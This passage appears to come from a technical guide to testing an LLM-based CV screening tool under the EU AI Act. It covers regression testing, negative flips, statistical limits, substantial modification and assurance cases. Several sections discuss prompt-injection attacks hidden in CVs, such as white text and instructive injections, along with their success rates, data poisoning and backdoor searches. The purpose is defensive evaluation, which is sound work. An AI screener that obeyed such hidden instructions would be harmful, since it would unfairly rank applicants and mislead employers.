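Repairing a weakness changes the system. If the provider of the CV tool deletes false hiring records and retrains the model, its earlier test reports no longer describe the current version. In regression testing, the provider runs both versions on the same cases to find new failures before employers and applicants do.

### The procedure

The test has five steps:

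1. Freeze a baseline. The provider keeps a working copy of the version on sale, including the model, prompt, text extractor, filters and settings.
2. Keep a versioned test suite. It contains ordinary CVs with recruiters' judgements, awkward files such as two-column scans, and CVs with hidden instructions. The version number shows whether a score moved because the tool changed or because somebody edited the suite.
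3. Run the old and new versions on the same cases under the same conditions.
4. Compare the results case by case.
5. Release the new version or block it, according to limits that the provider set before the run.

Saved results are a poor substitute for a working copy of the old version, because the provider also needs to try new cases on it. A provider that reaches its model through a supplier's online service cannot keep a copy, so it depends on the supplier to leave the old version available. The provider should choose a fixed version if the supplier offers one, because otherwise the model may change without warning. Running a small set of CVs through the model every day would at least reveal large unannounced changes.

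The provider should compare each new version with both its predecessor and the version that went through the conformity assessment. If the provider allows accuracy to fall by up to two percentage points per update, five updates that each lose 1.5 points could all pass against their predecessors, but the tool would then be 7.5 points less accurate than the assessed version.

### What should trigger a test

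| Trigger | Example for the CV tool | What might get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The provider trains on the latest hiring decisions | Scores for some groups of applicants |
| New data | The provider adds CVs from another profession | Scores in the professions already covered |
| Changed prompt | A new instruction gives recent experience more weight | Resistance to instructions hidden in CVs |
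| Changed filter | A looser rule keeps text that screen readers need | Protection against white text |
| Supplier's update | A new language model replaces the old one | Almost anything |
| Patch | An engineer fixes a security hole in the PDF reader | Text extraction from unusual files |
| Newly published attack | Somebody posts a new way to hide text | Nothing in the tool, but the old results no longer cover the known attacks |

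CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also includes organisational changes among those that can alter a system's risks. These changes are easy to miss because the software stays the same. If recruiters used to sample CVs from the whole list and now read only the top ten, the same ranking error does more harm.

Changes to components other than the model can cause negative flips too. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures how replacing the search component that finds documents for a system affects each query as well as average quality.

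A change to another company's product can also make a system perform worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarm limits on the ward. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores from a different range than the one its provider validated, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. A provider whose system depends on another company's output should therefore treat that company's updates as triggers for regression testing.

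### Counting negative flips

Suppose the provider tests a new version of the CV tool on 2,000 CVs. The old version agreed with the recruiters on 1,800 of them and the new one agrees on 1,840, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The comparison by case shows more:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 1,740 | 60 |
| **Old version wrong** | 100 | 100 |

The new version corrects 100 of the old version's errors but gets 60 cases wrong that the old version got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls the share of all test cases that go from right to wrong the negative flip rate. Here it is 60 of 2,000, or 3%.

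*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of cases that the old version got right, which gives 60 of 1,800, or 3.3%. The choice of denominator matters more for weaker models. In one of the paper's comparisons, 365 answers went from right to wrong, which is 12% of all 3,000 questions but 29% of the 1,245 that the old model had answered correctly. A test report should state which definition it uses.

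If the two versions made unrelated errors, the new one would fail on 8% of the 1,800 cases that the old one got right, which would be 144 flips. The actual number is 60, or 42% of that. Yan and colleagues call this ratio the relative negative flip rate. The two versions therefore share many of their errors, as one would expect of a tool and its update.

None of these rates measures how serious the flips are. A recruiter should read all 60 CVs, because losing 60 strong candidates who all took a career break is much worse than losing 60 borderline ones.

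### Is the difference real?

The new version is 40 cases ahead. To judge whether this could be luck, a tester can use McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. It uses only the 160 cases on which one version was right and the other wrong. If neither version were better overall, each of these cases would be like a coin toss, and about 80 would go each way. The test measures how far the result is from an even split:

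(gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (100 − 60)² / 160 = 10

If the versions were equally accurate, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 10 or more about 0.2% of the time. The new version is therefore very probably more accurate on CVs like these. Using the same CVs for both versions makes the test more sensitive. With a separate set of 2,000 CVs for each version and the same accuracies, the comparable value would be about 4.9.

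McNemar's test compares the number of cases gained with the number lost. If the new version had gained 60 cases and lost 60, the test statistic would be zero, even though 3% of the cases got worse.

### Non-inferiority margins

A provider often needs to show that an update does no appreciable harm, and finding no significant difference between versions is not enough to show that. Suppose 200 of the CVs are from applicants over 50. The old version gets 180 of them right and the new one 178, because the new version corrects four of the old errors but makes six new ones. McNemar's statistic is only 0.4, which is not significant, but with so few changed cases the test could easily miss a real decline.

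In a non-inferiority test, the provider has to rule out a harmful loss instead of merely failing to find one. Before the run, it sets a margin, the largest loss it is willing to accept, such as two percentage points. The new version passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies above −2 points. For a comparison on n shared cases, the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured change, and the standard error is approximately:

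√(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² / n) / n

For all 2,000 CVs, the measured change is +2.0 points (interval +0.8 to +3.2), so the new version passes. For the 200 older applicants, it is −1.0 point (interval −4.1 to +2.1), and the new version fails because a loss of four points is still plausible.

The provider could collect more CVs and test 2,000 from applicants over 50. If the proportions stayed the same, the interval would run from −1.98 to −0.02. The new version would narrowly pass, although it would also appear slightly worse for these applicants. The provider cannot determine from statistics whether such a loss is acceptable for a group that discrimination law protects.

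The AI Act prescribes neither test, but a margin that the provider sets and justifies before the run fits Article 9(8), which requires thresholds to be defined in advance.

### Systems whose answers vary

Language model output is often partly random, so a single run can show a flip that is due only to chance, or miss a real change.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured both kinds of error. The study asked small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, before and after an update. It applied the Reliable Change Index, a method from clinical psychology that separates a patient's real improvement from measurement error. The index divides the change in a score by the standard error of the difference, and a change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

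Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 1.6 points more accurate on average than Llama 3, but it did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. A comparison based on one run per version missed 42% of these reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it reported were noise.

The losses varied by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics, and an update of Alibaba's Qwen model got worse at law. The evidence of decline is weaker for Qwen, because the number of questions that got worse was no higher than Cacioli could produce by shuffling the version labels.

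The provider of the CV tool could run each CV ten times with each version. If a candidate reaches the top five in all ten runs with the old version but only two with the new one, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but a drop from six runs to four could easily be. Before calculating McNemar's statistic, the provider should reduce the runs for each CV to one result for each version, such as the majority verdict, because running 2,000 CVs ten times doesn't produce 20,000 independent results.

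Running every test ten times may be too expensive for a small company. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question give a reliability of 0.90, where 1 is perfect, so the provider could start with three and run only the doubtful cases again. Switching off the model's randomness would make runs easier to repeat, but the test would then cover a setting that customers may not use.

### Evidence that updates break things

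Retraining a model can produce negative flips even without a deliberate change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those were images that the first model classified correctly and the second did not, replacing the first with the second would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2%.

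In the best-known early example for chatbots, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Cacioli cites these figures as evidence of drift. A company that had built a product on GPT-4 could have seen its own results change as much without changing its code.

Sheng and Lu looked for negative flips in real updates to open models. The table gives their results for five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

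| Benchmark | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Previously correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25–29% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29–47% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3–24% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5–55% |
| HumanEval | Programming | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10–25% |
| MBPP | Programming | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10–14% |

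The new Mistral model was 1.8 points more accurate on MATH than the old one, but it failed 248 of the 449 problems the old model had solved. This was the largest such loss on MATH.

These rates probably overstate the problem for a good product. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they answered the multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so some of the "correct" answers were probably lucky guesses. On GSM8K, the strongest old model got about nine in ten questions right, and its successor got only 2.6% of those wrong, close to the 3.3% in the CV example.

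The suite needs cases that the old version handled confidently, even though testing only the uncertain ones would take less effort. On MMLU-Pro, flips were more common among the old model's low-confidence answers, but the link was weaker in mathematics and close to absent on HumanEval.

### Security regression

Every successful attack should become a regression test. The provider stores the altered CV, the system version it worked against, what the attacker was assumed to know, and the method used to produce the CV. Rerunning these attacks takes little effort and shows whether a fixed vulnerability has returned, for instance because an engineer loosened the filter for invisible text.

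A perfect score on the stored attacks is weak evidence that the new version is secure. Differently worded attacks may still succeed, and the comparison favours the new version because the collection contains only attacks that defeated an older one. If the tool's scores vary, some of those attacks succeeded by luck and would fail if repeated against the same version. The provider should therefore rerun the stored attacks on the old version too.

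In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) found in experiments that image classifiers that were more robust overall than the models they replaced could still fail on inputs where attacks on the older models had been unsuccessful. They call each such failure a robustness negative flip. To find one, the tester searches for a successful attack on the same input against each version separately, and counts a flip if the search fails against the old version but succeeds against the new one.

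The same method works for the CV tool. Suppose a tester runs a fresh attack against each version, using the same 1,000 low-ranked CVs and the same budget. The attack lifts 16 CVs into the top five with the old version and 12 with the new one, so the attack success rate falls from 1.6% to 1.2%. But only seven CVs reach the top five with both versions. The other five successes against the new version are robustness negative flips, a rate of 0.5%, and may indicate a weakness that the update introduced.

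Some of the five may be due to luck in the search, and repeating the search would help to separate these from real regressions. Angioni and colleagues worked with small changes to images, so their method is less exact when applied to hidden text.

Testers should design new attacks that take into account the new version's defences and anything published since the last test, and add those that succeed to the stored collection. The provider should withhold some of the collection from its developers, who might otherwise adjust a filter until it blocks only the attacks in the suite.

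The provider's own fine-tuning needs the same check. Training on CVs can change the parameters that underlie the supplier's safeguards, including any training to ignore instructions in documents, and may unintentionally weaken those safeguards. The provider should attack the tool with the supplier's original model, then again with the fine-tuned one. An attack success rate that the supplier published for the original model does not cover the fine-tuned model.

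### Releasing or blocking the update

The provider can now compare the results with its limits:

| Check | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 2,000 CVs | Whole interval above −2 points | +0.8 to +3.2 | Pass |
| Accuracy on 200 CVs from applicants over 50 | Whole interval above −2 points | −4.1 to +2.1 | Fail |
| Negative flip rate | At most 4% | 3% | Pass |
| Stored attacks | No success that the old version blocked | None | Pass |
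| Fresh attacks | At most 2% succeed | 1.2% | Pass |

A single failed check blocks the update, even if the average result is good. If the provider lets a large gain elsewhere outweigh a failed check for older applicants, it no longer has a limit for that group.

The provider can then collect more CVs or train the model again. Yan and colleagues propose a training method that makes a new model imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right. In one of their tests, it cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. A provider can use this method only if it controls the training.

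Another option is to keep both versions and send the riskiest inputs to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested this on three updates, sending 10% of the inputs to the old model. When they chose those inputs by comparing the two models' outputs, they repaired 27% to 31% of the negative flips. Accuracy clearly improved in only one of the three updates, because using the old model also undid some of the new model's corrections.

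Blocking an update also carries risk, because the old version stays in use with its weaknesses. If a patch fixes a vulnerability that applicants are already exploiting, the provider may reasonably run a short test, release the patch and complete the full suite afterwards. It should write this exception into its procedures beforehand, or it may end up treating every late update as an emergency.

### When a change is a substantial modification

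The European Commission's online text of Article 43(4) also requires a new conformity assessment after any update that is a "substantial modification", even if only the current deployer will continue to use the system.

Under Article 3(23), a change after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

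If "affects" includes slight changes in accuracy or security, it covers nearly every update, and even an improvement could require a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page supports a broad reading, because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on EU product rules, points to a narrower test. As CERRE explains, the test is whether a change that the original risk assessment did not foresee has altered the nature of the hazard or increased the risk. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. This reading is more practical for a product that changes every few months, but the Blue Guide is not binding and Article 3(23) does not mention an increase in risk.

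For security, CERRE also looks to the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. Under that guidance, it matters whether an update gives attackers a new way in, makes a new kind of attack possible, or makes a known risk more likely or more harmful. If a new version of the CV tool can open web links in a CV, for example, applicants could hide instructions on a web page. None of the stored attacks covers that route, so the update could pass the entire old suite and still be substantial.

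CERRE discusses several changes to a tool that a retailer uses to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. For each change, the table adds how a regression test could help.

| Change | What a test can measure | What a test cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer also evaluates staff for promotion, using performance reviews and video analysis | Accuracy on the new data | The purpose has changed, so the modification is probably substantial |
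| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Accuracy for the additional jobs | Whether the assessed purpose included them |
| The retailer retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications | Shifts between groups of applicants | Whether the initial assessment covered retraining |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Who gains or loses a place | Whether the initial assessment covered those settings |
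| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Negative flips and attack success rates | Whether the vendor planned for the replacement |

In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count as substantial, and set numerical thresholds where feasible. A general limit on negative flips would be a poor threshold, because a 3% rate of negative flips can be harmless in one system and discriminatory in another.

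### Planned changes and systems that keep learning

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning for updates in the first one. For the CV tool, the plan might allow quarterly retraining on the same kind of data from the same sources. It would list the regression tests, their limits and what happens after a failure. The first assessment would then cover any update that passed the tests, but not one that broke a limit.

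CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broad to make the initial assessment. A plan that covers "any future language model" would be hard to defend because nobody can assess the risks of a model that does not exist yet, though providers have an obvious incentive to write one. A plan for replacements from the same supplier, with strict accuracy and security tests, would be easier to defend, but it is uncertain whether authorities will accept it.

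Article 43(4) has a rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Quarterly retraining by engineers does not fit that description well, so the provider of the CV tool should rely on the general exception for planned changes instead.

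A system that learns every day has no separate releases to block, so its provider can save a copy at fixed intervals, run the suite on it and return to an earlier copy if the results break a limit. This also offers some protection against poisoning. If applicants steer what the tool learns, the resulting change is hardly one the provider determined in advance, and a sudden rise in negative flips may be the first sign of it.

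### What a regression result can prove

Clearly failing a regression test is strong evidence that a change affects compliance. If the attack success rate rises from 1.2% to 9% and the provider's own limit is 2%, the provider would struggle to argue that the update is routine maintenance. As long as the provider blocks the update, however, the system on the market has not changed and needs no new assessment.

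Passing a regression test proves less than failing one, because the high-risk requirements also cover matters such as record keeping and human oversight, which a comparison of rankings does not measure. A new version could rank every CV as before but stop showing recruiters the reasons for a score, which would make mistakes harder for them to notice. The test also cannot show whether the intended purpose has changed. If the provider starts marketing the same software for deciding promotions, the purpose is different even if there are no negative flips.

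A provider needs dated documents to show that it planned a change. A regression report can show that an update stayed within the plan's limits, but the plan must predate the update.

The report is useful even if the change is substantial. CERRE notes that, under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect. A case-by-case comparison helps to show which aspects those are. This could save a face-recognition provider that has to pay a notified body a good deal of money. The maker of the CV tool would save somewhat less, because it does its own assessment.

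### Systems already on the market

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", under the amended Article 111(2) in the Official Journal of the European Union. This test is different from the one for substantial modification. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification still give the exemption's old cut-off date of 2 August 2026, which the amendment has replaced.

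The exemption does not cover practices the Act bans. It is also temporary for systems intended for public authorities. Providers and deployers of these systems must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes.

The Act does not define a significant change in design or explain how it differs from a substantial modification. Authorities may treat the two alike, but Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification by reference to what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment, and many older systems will never have had one. A provider that wants to rely on the exemption should therefore keep an unchanged copy of the version on sale the day before the rules apply (1 December 2027 for the CV tool), together with its design documents and test results, as a baseline for comparing every later version.

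Regression results are weaker evidence here, because they measure behaviour and Article 111 concerns design. Switching to a new language model may change the tool's design even if the tool ranks all 2,000 test CVs as before. Retraining the existing model on new records may change dozens of results without changing the design. The provider needs to document both kinds of change, and an authority that sees a large change in behaviour will probably want to know what caused it.

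The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid updates, including ones that would improve security. A small patch that only fixes a vulnerability is unlikely to be a significant change in design, and a regression test can support this by showing that the attack no longer works and ordinary rankings stayed the same. Replacing a vulnerable language model is harder to describe as a small patch. A provider that keeps the old model to preserve its exemption leaves applicants with a tool that becomes easier to manipulate as attacks improve.

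## Building a compliance case from test results

Before the CV tool goes on sale, its provider has test reports on hidden text, false hiring records, data leaks and several updates. Each report covers one weakness in one version. To sign the declaration of conformity, the provider needs to explain how these results support a claim of compliance with Article 15(5) and where they fall short.

Engineers call such an argument an assurance case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. It breaks one main claim into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. The AI Act does not require an assurance case, but the provider has to document its tests anyway, and this structure makes a missing test easier to spot.

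According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the case should name the versions of the system and model, the conditions under which the claim applies, the assumptions behind it, and the changes that require the developer to check it again. The paper also warns against adding up pieces of evidence that share a weakness. Suppose one engineer writes the CV tool's filter for invisible text, reviews its code and designs the attacks on it. If the engineer never thought of text in a tiny font, the review and the test will both miss it, so together they prove little more than either does alone.

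### Claims and evidence

The claim "the CV tool is secure" is too vague to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) requires a claim to state the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for passing. In the paper, "robustness" includes resistance to attacks as well as to faults, so the method also suits what the Act calls cybersecurity.

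The table applies this to the CV tool and pairs each claim with a regression test to keep it current. The limits are examples, and a provider would have to justify its own.

| Attack class | Claim to support | Adversarial test | Regression test | Document | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An outsider would need more than 600 false records to plant a working trigger | Send planted records through the intake process and train test copies on them | Repeat when the filters, data sources or training method change | Data-intake log and planted-sample report | Resistance to kinds of poison the engineer did not plant |
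| Model poisoning | The model comes from the named supplier, and a search found no trigger | Search the model, and measure the search on copies with planted backdoors | Check the file's hash and repeat the search for each new model | Supplier agreement and search report | Absence of triggers that the search cannot find |
| Adversarial examples, including hidden instructions | Fewer than 1% of attacks lift a low-ranked CV into the top five | Make at least 299 independent attempts, then run an adaptive campaign | Rerun stored attacks on the old and new versions, then try fresh ones | Signed test report with the threat model | Resistance to attacks that nobody tried |
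| Confidentiality attacks | Membership inference finds at most 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Attack with CVs from inside and outside the training data | Repeat after each fine-tuning, because different CVs may become exposed | Privacy test report | Safety from stronger attacks, and of each individual applicant |
| Model flaws | No known irrelevant detail lifts more than 1% of low-ranked CVs into the top five | Add such details to 500 CVs and search for others | Retest every detail that ever worked | List of flaws and corrections | Absence of shortcuts that nobody has found |

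### Evidence for the five actions

Of the five actions in Article 15(5), an adversarial test measures prevention most directly, because it shows whether the altered CV reaches the top five. It can also measure detection, if the tester counts how many attacks and how many honest CVs set off an alert. The other three actions depend largely on what people do afterwards.

| Action | Main evidence | Example for the CV tool |
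|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Adversarial test | No success in 299 attempts |
| Detect | Adversarial test with honest CVs included | Share of attacks flagged, and share of honest CVs flagged |
| Respond | Drill | Time from the first alert to the suspension of the account |
| Resolve | Process record, then a regression test | Cause of the weakness, the correction, and proof that the old attack now fails |
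| Control | Drill and process record | Time needed to restore the previous version and correct the affected rankings |

A drill can reveal delays in responding to an attack that a written incident procedure would not. For example, a manager might stage a successful attack at five o'clock on a Friday. The alert appears within minutes, so the tool passes its detection test. But if nobody reads the alert until nine on Monday, recruiters have had 64 hours to use a manipulated list.

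*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates tests, which measure how a system behaves, from controls, such as procedures and records. It lists red-teaming as a test, and incident reporting and complaint channels as controls.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the provider wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of hidden-text attacks succeed. If the true rate were 1%, each attempt would fail with probability 0.99, and the chance of n failures in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 299. The provider can therefore make the claim if 299 independent attempts all fail.

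Stricter limits require more clean attempts for the same confidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 clean attempts and a limit of 0.01% requires 29,956.

By this standard, the provider's earlier test did not show that the success rate was below the 2% limit. Six of 500 CVs reached the top five, a rate of 1.2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.4% at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 2%, no more than four CVs could have reached the top five.

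A test that allows no successful attacks needs the fewest attempts, but it fails many systems that are within the limit. If the CV tool's true rate were 0.5%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a successful attack. The provider could instead make 913 attempts and allow up to four successful attacks, which would support the same claim and raise the tool's chance of passing to 52%.

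The provider must choose the test plan before the run and report every run. Otherwise it could repeat the 299-attempt test with new attacks until it got a run in which none succeeded. A tool with a true attack success rate of 1% would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

Even a true attack success rate of 1% may give little protection against a persistent attacker. If each try has an independent 1% chance, at least one succeeds in 63% of campaigns of 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To keep the risk per campaign below 5%, the provider would need a success rate of about 0.05% per try, and about 5,800 test attempts with no successes to support that figure. Limiting each applicant to five uploads would be easier and would reduce the risk to 4.9%, provided the applicant can't open more accounts.

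The 1% and 63% figures are both attack success rates for the same tool. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that researchers often compare such figures as though they measured the same thing. A rate depends on the threat model, who or what judges success, and whether the tester counts single attempts or the best of many. An employer choosing between two CV tools needs to know all three. Otherwise, it may choose the tool that had the easier test.

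### Independent attempts and working attacks

The figure of 299 applies only if the attempts are independent, like separate tosses of a coin. An engineer might instead write 30 hidden instructions and put each into ten CVs. If one wording fails on the first CV, it will probably fail on the other nine, so these 300 attempts provide less information than 300 independent ones would.

Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

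effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per wording, and ρ measures how similar the results for one wording are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 attempts provide about as much evidence as 158 independent ones. A tool with a true rate of 1% would then pass roughly 20% of the time instead of 5%. The correction is approximate, but similar results within a wording certainly reduce the evidence. A provider can avoid most of the problem by writing more wordings and using each one less often.

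In adaptive testing, where a tester learns from each failed attempt, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 attempts. Ten separate campaigns without a successful attack are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26% per campaign, and it would take 59 such campaigns to show that the rate is below 5%.

The attacks must also be capable of succeeding. Kaur recommends trying them first on a system with a known weakness, which the provider of the CV tool can do by switching off the filter. Before the provider added the filter, 8% of the attacks succeeded. If none had, a clean result with the filter on would have been worthless as evidence.

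Even an 8% success rate suggests that the engineer's attacks were weak. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested CV screening with nine language models and found that some types of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. In one set of results, a defence written into the model's prompt reduced the average success rate from 34.8% to 24.5%, still far above 1%. Success may not mean the same thing in the two tests, but the provider should try these attack types before relying on its own attacks.

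### Nine successes after an update

Suppose the tool passes because none of 300 attacks succeeds, and the provider stores the attacks. The supplier then releases a new language model. The provider reruns all 300 attacks, and nine CVs reach the top five.

The measured rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4% to 5.6%. The update fails because even the lower end is above 1%. This interval uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which works directly from the binomial distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the method's intervals as often too wide, but guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. The more familiar approximation, based on the normal distribution, would give 1.1% to 4.9%. If none of the 300 attempts had succeeded, that approximation would give an interval containing only 0%, wrongly implying that the true rate is exactly zero.

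With between one and seven successes, the interval would have included 1%, so the test could not have shown whether the tool met the limit. The provider should decide in advance how to handle such a result. Since it has to demonstrate compliance, the sensible rule is to block the tool's release until further tests show that it meets the limit.

The interval also assumes that developers did not tune the new version to block the stored attacks.

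### Whether the tested attacks represent real ones

Every figure so far comes from tests using attacks that the provider chose. Kaur shows that finding no failures in testing puts no limit on failures in real use unless the test inputs are representative of real ones. A tool might resist every attack in the test and still fail against every attack that applicants use.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found hidden instructions in about 1% of the real CVs it searched. *ResumeShield* (2026), which discusses that study, reports that the sample was about 200,000 CVs from a commercial screening company and that the share had risen over the previous one to two years. One recurring technique was to write text in the background colour.

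A provider could build its test from such examples, but detectors find only the hidden text they recognise, so red-teamers need to add others.

Test results can depend as much on the choice of attack as on the choice of model. *ResumeShield* provides an open benchmark with nine ways of hiding text, two families of hidden content and an adaptive attacker. It counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) compared what it calls descriptive and instructive injections in a pool of equally good CVs. Against GPT-4o-mini, descriptive injections succeeded 7.4% of the time and instructive ones 59.7%, so a provider that tested that model only with descriptive injections would have missed the much higher success rate of instructive ones. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, both kinds succeeded about 86% of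 the time.

The measured effect also depends on the quality of the altered CV. In a mixed pool with DeepSeek-V3.2, instructive injections moved weak candidates up by an average of 6.5 places, but strong candidates, who had less room to rise, by only 2.0. A test with mostly strong CVs would therefore make the attack look less harmful.

The provider should therefore report results for each technique. If it divides 300 attempts among nine ways of hiding text, each gets about 33, and no successes in 33 attempts shows only that the rate for that technique is below about 9%. Supporting a 1% limit for every technique would take 2,691 attempts in total. Automated tests can reach that number, and the results would cover an attacker who finds the most effective technique and uses only that one.

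### Who decides what is appropriate

The Act does not specify whether 1% is an appropriate limit. A checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, uses a yes-or-no question to establish whether cybersecurity test evidence exists, but leaves whether the protections are strong enough and proportionate to the risk to judgement in context.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that standards should guide this judgement for robustness, which it takes to include resistance to deliberate attacks. It begins with two questions: which aspect of performance must stay stable, and which disturbances must the system withstand? The answers depend on the use, the data and the model. General standards would set common principles and terms, and standards for each field would list the relevant risks. The European standards organisations would maintain a repository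 of tests, benchmarks and good practice, to which providers could propose additions.

Tamponi and colleagues compared two published studies of systems that detect disease in medical images, but did not test this framework. The kidney-cancer study attacked its model with six methods, each at three strengths. The tuberculosis study trained its model on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. The comparison supports the argument that similar products can need very different tests, but not the claim that the proposed framework would lead to better tests. For the CV tool, a standard for hiring systems could at least list the common ways of hiding text. Somebody would still have to set the limit, and providers that contribute to a repository have a reason to propose tests they can pass.

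Buscemi and colleagues divide the Act's obligations into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities, and label each activity as a test or a control. For resistance to attacks, the only activity is to check whether the developer has carried out red-teaming. An assessor could mark this as complete whether the company made 299 varied attempts or three. The mapping is therefore more useful for finding missing work than for judging the quality of completed work, and Buscemi and colleagues describe it as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

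The mapping has been tried on a real product, an AI system from the Swedish vehicle maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The team had tested the system with synthetic attacks, but the published results include no success rate or limit. Some entries in the mapping describe completed work, while others list what the developers should provide. The trial shows that engineers can fill in the mapping for a complex product, but it does not show that the mapping can distinguish secure systems from insecure ones. Vehicles also fall under Section B of Annex I, so Article 15 would probably apply to this system only through vehicle legislation.

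The closest match to the CV tool is the toolkit in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, which researchers developed with the software and compliance teams of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. It contains 94 checklist items and 488 questions, which developers answer with evidence such as test results. For Article 15, developers state which cybersecurity indicators and thresholds the provider chose and why. Other questions cover white text in CVs and, separately, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks. The suggested evidence includes reports of regressions after model changes.

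The paper illustrates the toolkit with a simplified example, calculating a candidate's matching score, and leaves studies with real users to future work. It considers a system that uses a supplier's model without further training, so the maker of the CV tool would have to add questions about its own fine-tuning. The toolkit requires a provider to write down its reasons, which an authority can then challenge. But a company could answer all 488 questions and still choose a limit that is too lenient.

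In each of these approaches, the provider still chooses the limit unless a standard sets it, and an authority or court can later reject it. The provider can start by estimating the harm a limit would allow. Suppose employers use the CV tool for 2,000 vacancies a year, with 300 applications each. If 1% of those 600,000 CVs contain hidden instructions and 1% of the attacks succeed, about 60 manipulated CVs a year reach a top five, and each may push out somebody who deserved the place. With a limit of 2%, there would be about 120. If 10% of CVs contained hidden instructions, a 1% success rate would produce about 600, so the provider would have to reconsider the limit even though the tool was no easier to attack.

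How sure the provider must be is a separate decision, and Kaur offers a way to make it explicit. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To distinguish a system that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 0.5% of the time, the regulator should ask for 915 attempts without a failure, about three times the 299 in the basic test. The factor of 100 is a value judgement, but others can see it and challenge it.

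### The objection that tests cannot prove security

Programmers have long said that testing can show that bugs exist, but never that none are left. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risks are low, particularly if it had little access or few resources. On this view, no number of failed attacks could show that the CV tool complies with Article 15.

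Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, not a guarantee, so the provider has to show that attacks succeed rarely enough. Tests can provide evidence of that. Kaur compares a system that fails 1% of the time with one that fails 0.5% of the time. Finding no successful attacks in 520 attempts can be strong evidence for the lower rate, because it makes the odds that the system has that rate about 14 times higher than before the test. If one attempt succeeds, the odds are still about seven times higher, because a system with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. A system can therefore meet a limit on its failure rate even if testing finds a weakness.

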